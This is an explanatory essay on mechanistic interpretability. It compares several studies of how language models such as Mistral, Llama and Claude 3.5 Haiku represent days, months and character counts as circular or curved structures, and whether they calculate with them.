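Engels and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using questions that add 1 to 7 days to a day of the week or 1 to 12 months to a month. Without intervention, Mistral answered 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, while Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly. Both models did very poorly on the equivalent sums in plain numbers, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

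To locate the circle in a layer, they reduced the activations at the name of the day to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle. They then moved the activation to the place of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, because the rest might contain a second copy of the original day. The experiment therefore tests whether the circle alone carries enough information for the model to reach the answer, not whether the model could reach it without the circle.

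In the early layers of both models, moving the day or month around the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the target day or month. It usually had more effect than replacing only the five components, as one would expect if the rest of the activation contains a second copy. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token of the prompt.

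The researchers measured the effect as the score for the original answer minus the score for the new one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference on the day questions was −2.58 after the intervention. A difference of that size makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original.

The probe alone is weak evidence that the days are in calendar order. Seven days can differ along at most six dimensions, and the probe uses five. If all five distinguish the days, a probe fitted to a circle with the days in random order would still explain about 83 percent of the variance on average, compared with about 45 percent for twelve months. Repeating the intervention with a scrambled circle would show how much the calendar order contributes.

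A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Engels and colleagues used the plane of the day circle they had found with an SAE. This plane has only two dimensions, and the SAE learned it without labels for days. The difference at layer 8 was −2.01, only slightly weaker. The plane also worked better in other layers. When they applied the ordinary probe and the SAE plane from layer 8 at layer 6, the probe had no effect (0.03), while the plane gave −2.32.

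They also moved the activation to 2,100 points inside and outside the circle and recorded Mistral's answer at each one. They concluded that the angle encodes the day.

These experiments show that the models read the day from the circle, but not how they add. A model could rotate Monday two steps around the circle, or it could read "Monday" from the circle, convert it to the number 1, add 2 and convert the result back to a day. In either case, moving the activation to Thursday would change the answer to Saturday.

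### Adding months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of one of these models, uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

They first located the step where the model combines the month with the number to add. For each layer, they searched for a small set of directions, 8 for months, that they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. For example, putting the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, just before the feed-forward step of layer 18, swapping the month or the number gave the predicted answer at least 93 percent of the time. After that step, the success rate for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points,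 and swapping the result began to work. The same change occurred at layer 18 for days, hours and plain addition.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for circles with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues had used. They found a circle for the month or day in the question at that word's own token, throughout the layers. At the last token, where the model does the addition, a circle for the answer appeared only around layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the result.

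The strongest evidence comes from swaps between different tasks. September is both the 9th and the 21st month if one keeps counting past December, so the sums 9 and 21 would be the same point on a circle of months. Feucht and colleagues took the result at layer 18 from questions about months and inserted it into plain addition prompts. The model produced different numbers for 9 and 21. Inserting the result for six months after August made it more likely to answer 14 (8 + 6). In over 60 percent of cases the answer was the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and the swap never made the model name a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the swap produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases.

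The reverse swaps also worked. Putting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. The success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy for months and at least 40 percent for days and hours. The researchers had found the directions separately for each task, so their search could not have made sums and months interchangeable.

The number code at layer 18 also uses circles, but they have nothing to do with the calendar. Each circle records the sum's remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. On the circle of 10, for example, 14 is at 4 tenths of a turn and 2 is at 2 tenths, so the model can tell them apart even though both mean February. Adding 100 to a sum doesn't change its position on any of these circles, which may explain the answers that were too high by exactly 100. (Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has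 no need to represent the hundreds in sums about months.)

In the feed-forward step of layer 18, 28 neurons (0.2 percent of the total) perform most of the addition. Each one responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Feucht and colleagues switched off either these neurons or all the others in that step. The calendar and clock questions involved adding at most one full cycle.

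| Task | All neurons on | The 28 switched off | All others switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 92 | 41 | 90 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |

Accuracy without the 28 neurons is still well above guessing, so other parts of the model must contribute.

The evidence is less clear for days than for months. When the researchers inserted results for days into addition prompts, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. In another experiment, they got the best results by treating Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. When they tried to write a new sum directly into the number circles, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, and the method worked better on average than on individual prompts.

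Feucht and colleagues also point to the model's mistakes. A circle has no first month, so rotating past December should be as easy as rotating past June. Llama-3.1-8B answered every problem correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent of them when it was higher.

This argument is weaker than the one from the swaps because the mistakes may depend on the wording. Of the 144 questions with 1 to 12 months to add, 78 go past December. Llama-3.1-8B got about a third of these wrong, yet Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on all 144 when Engels and colleagues worded them differently and compared only the scores for the names of months. The two models are closely related, so the wording or the scoring could explain much of the difference. Feucht and colleagues found that switching off the 28 neurons also reduced accuracy on several other wordings, but they did not test the one Engels and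 colleagues used.

The two studies are compatible if the model uses the circle to store the month in the question but not to do the addition. Engels and colleagues intervened at the name of the day or month, mostly before the model had combined it with the number to add. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at that token. They didn't repeat the earlier interventions, but nothing in their results suggests that those would fail. Their results do undermine, at least for Llama, the stronger claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

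Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution against generalizing from it, so Mistral could still add by rotation. They also tested only questions about later dates, not earlier ones or the time between two dates. They didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February. The circle that appears in the later layers could play a part in that conversion, or it could reflect how similar the months are as possible next words.

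### Counting characters along a curve

Clearer evidence that a language model calculates by rotation comes from a different task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. Its input doesn't include these numbers, because it receives text as tokens of varying length.

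They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions account for 95 percent of its variance. Ten features found by a method related to the SAE cover overlapping stretches of the curve, much as groups of SAE latents do for other curved structures.

Their interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's dimensions from an early layer substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, they used a text with lines of up to 50 characters, in which the model had reached character 42 and was about to write "aluminum". The word and its full stop need ten characters, so the model should start a new line. The researchers subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, leaving the rest of the activation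 unchanged. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the curve's six dimensions.

The model compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to the other. An attention head, the part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens to draw on, transforms two activations and takes their inner product. Suppose that a count i and a width k are at angles θᵢ and θₖ on a circle, and the head rotates the count by δ. The inner product is then

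cos(θᵢ + δ − θₖ)

The inner product is largest when the width exceeds the count by δ, so the head responds when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. The real curve has more than two dimensions, but the same principle applies. If the model stored the width and the count along a straight line, the inner product would be a multiple of i times k, which keeps growing and doesn't peak at any particular difference.

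Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this rotation. Before it, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the direction for each count lines up almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. Several heads rotate by different amounts, and a single head is not enough. One head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, and adding the outputs of the others removes the ambiguity.

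A later step puts the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit on the line from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random line break above a random position without one 91 percent of the time.

They also used their account of the mechanism to predict mistakes. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect were mostly related to code or punctuation.

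This example helps interpret the months because compression and calculation seem to shape the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues started with 150 artificial vectors around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. Projecting them into five dimensions made the similarity rise and fall with distance, as it does between the model's own count vectors. They interpret this pattern as interference between features that share too few dimensions. The heads then rotate the resulting curve, and the extra dimensions make this rotation possible. A model can therefore calculate with a curve even when the curve's detailed shape comes from a shortage of dimensions.

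### Circles and maps without correlated inputs

Prieto and colleagues argue that some circles have nothing to do with superposition. They distinguish two ways in which a network can represent something. A presence-coding feature signals that something is true, such as that the current word is "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature is a number v, such as a coordinate or a cosine, that one can read from the activation h with a weighted sum:

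v ≈ w · h + b

If a network stores the cosine and sine of an angle in this way, plotting one against the other gives a circle, even if no features overlap.

To show that this happens without correlations between inputs, they trained two small networks. The first adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. It represents each input as a learned list of 100 numbers, joins the two lists, and passes them through three hidden layers. Each pair of inputs occurs only once in the training and test data combined, so no pair appears more often than any other.

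The task comes from work by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023 on small transformers trained to add in the same way. Those networks represent each number as an angle, or as several angles with different periods, and in what researchers call the clock algorithm they add by combining sines and cosines:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With the angles x = 2πa/113 and y = 2πb/113, adding 113 to a or b adds a full turn to its angle and leaves its position on the circle unchanged, so taking the remainder requires no separate step. Llama, by contrast, does the addition and the conversion to a month in separate steps.

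The second network receives two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and has to predict in which of eight compass directions one lies from the other. It never receives their coordinates, but once it has learned its own, it can find the direction by subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's. Prieto and colleagues trained a probe to read latitude and longitude from the network's representations of some of the cities. On cities not used to train it, the probe had an average R-squared of 0.98.

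They then tested whether the networks use these values. In one test, they kept only the directions that carry the values and removed the information in all the others, which make up over 90 percent of the dimensions. In the other, they removed only the value directions.

| Network | Unchanged | Only value directions kept | Value directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |
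| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |

Guessing gives 0.9 percent on the addition task. It gives 12.5 percent on the city task if the eight directions are equally common, and more if they aren't, so 22.4 percent may be little better than a good guess. The value directions are therefore necessary for good performance and nearly sufficient for it. The small loss of accuracy when they are all that remains suggests that the networks also use some information stored elsewhere. (The paper's text says that the researchers replaced the other dimensions with their average, while the caption to the results says they set them to zero.)

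### Can co-occurrence tell the two kinds apart?

Prieto and colleagues propose a rule for distinguishing these structures. An arrangement of features that matches how often they occur together points to superposition, while one that doesn't match points to value-coding. They present the rule as a principled test but leave its use on more complex, real-world cases to future research.

The rule works for the network that adds numbers. Its inputs have no cyclic co-occurrence, so compressing them could not produce a circle. Inputs and answers have no cyclic co-occurrence either, because every number appears with every possible answer equally often.

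The city network is a less clear case because its input cities, though uncorrelated with one another, are correlated with the answers. Seattle is north-west of most other cities and Miami is south-east of most, so a table of how often each city goes with each answer already contains a rough map. A network could learn part of its map by compressing that table. This matters more for a language model, because the answers are part of the text it learns from. If its training text includes "two months after January is March", that written calculation makes January and March co-occur more often.

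The rule also can't exclude value-coding when the arrangement does match co-occurrence. For example, months co-occur cyclically, which is enough to produce a circle in word embeddings, and language models also answer questions that require adding months. The rule would attribute the circle to superposition whether or not a model calculated with it.

Twelve months arranged around a circle satisfy the definitions of both presence-coding and value-coding, so the definitions don't settle the question either. A linear classifier can pick out any one month, because each month lies further along its own direction than the others do. The cosine and sine of a month's position can also be read out as weighted sums.

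Removing the circle's directions would not show whether a network computes with the circle. Suppose a network stores the months in a plane only to save space, and later layers use the plane only to identify the month. Keeping only that plane would preserve the network's performance on questions about months, and removing the plane would ruin it, just as in the two networks that calculate with values. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene where the calculation happens, as Feucht and colleagues did when they checked whether the model distinguishes 9 from 21.

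In the most plausible account of Llama, word statistics are enough to explain why a circle forms at the name of the month, and later layers can then read the month from it and pass it to a general mechanism for adding numbers. GPT-2 small also has such circles, although it cannot do the arithmetic. Another model could compute by rotating the same circle, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its curve of character counts, and the circle's shape alone would not show which method a model uses.

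An experiment could separate the two influences by making them conflict. One could train a small language model on text in which each month's name co-occurs most often with its neighbors in a shuffled circular order, along with calendar sums that use the normal order. The shuffle would have to be irregular, because a network could also add months by rotating around a regular ring, for example one that advances five months at each step. If co-occurrence alone determines the geometry, the model should learn a circle in the shuffled order. If the model calculates by rotation, it should also learn a circle in an order that works for addition. Moving the activation around each circle in turn would show which one changes the answers.
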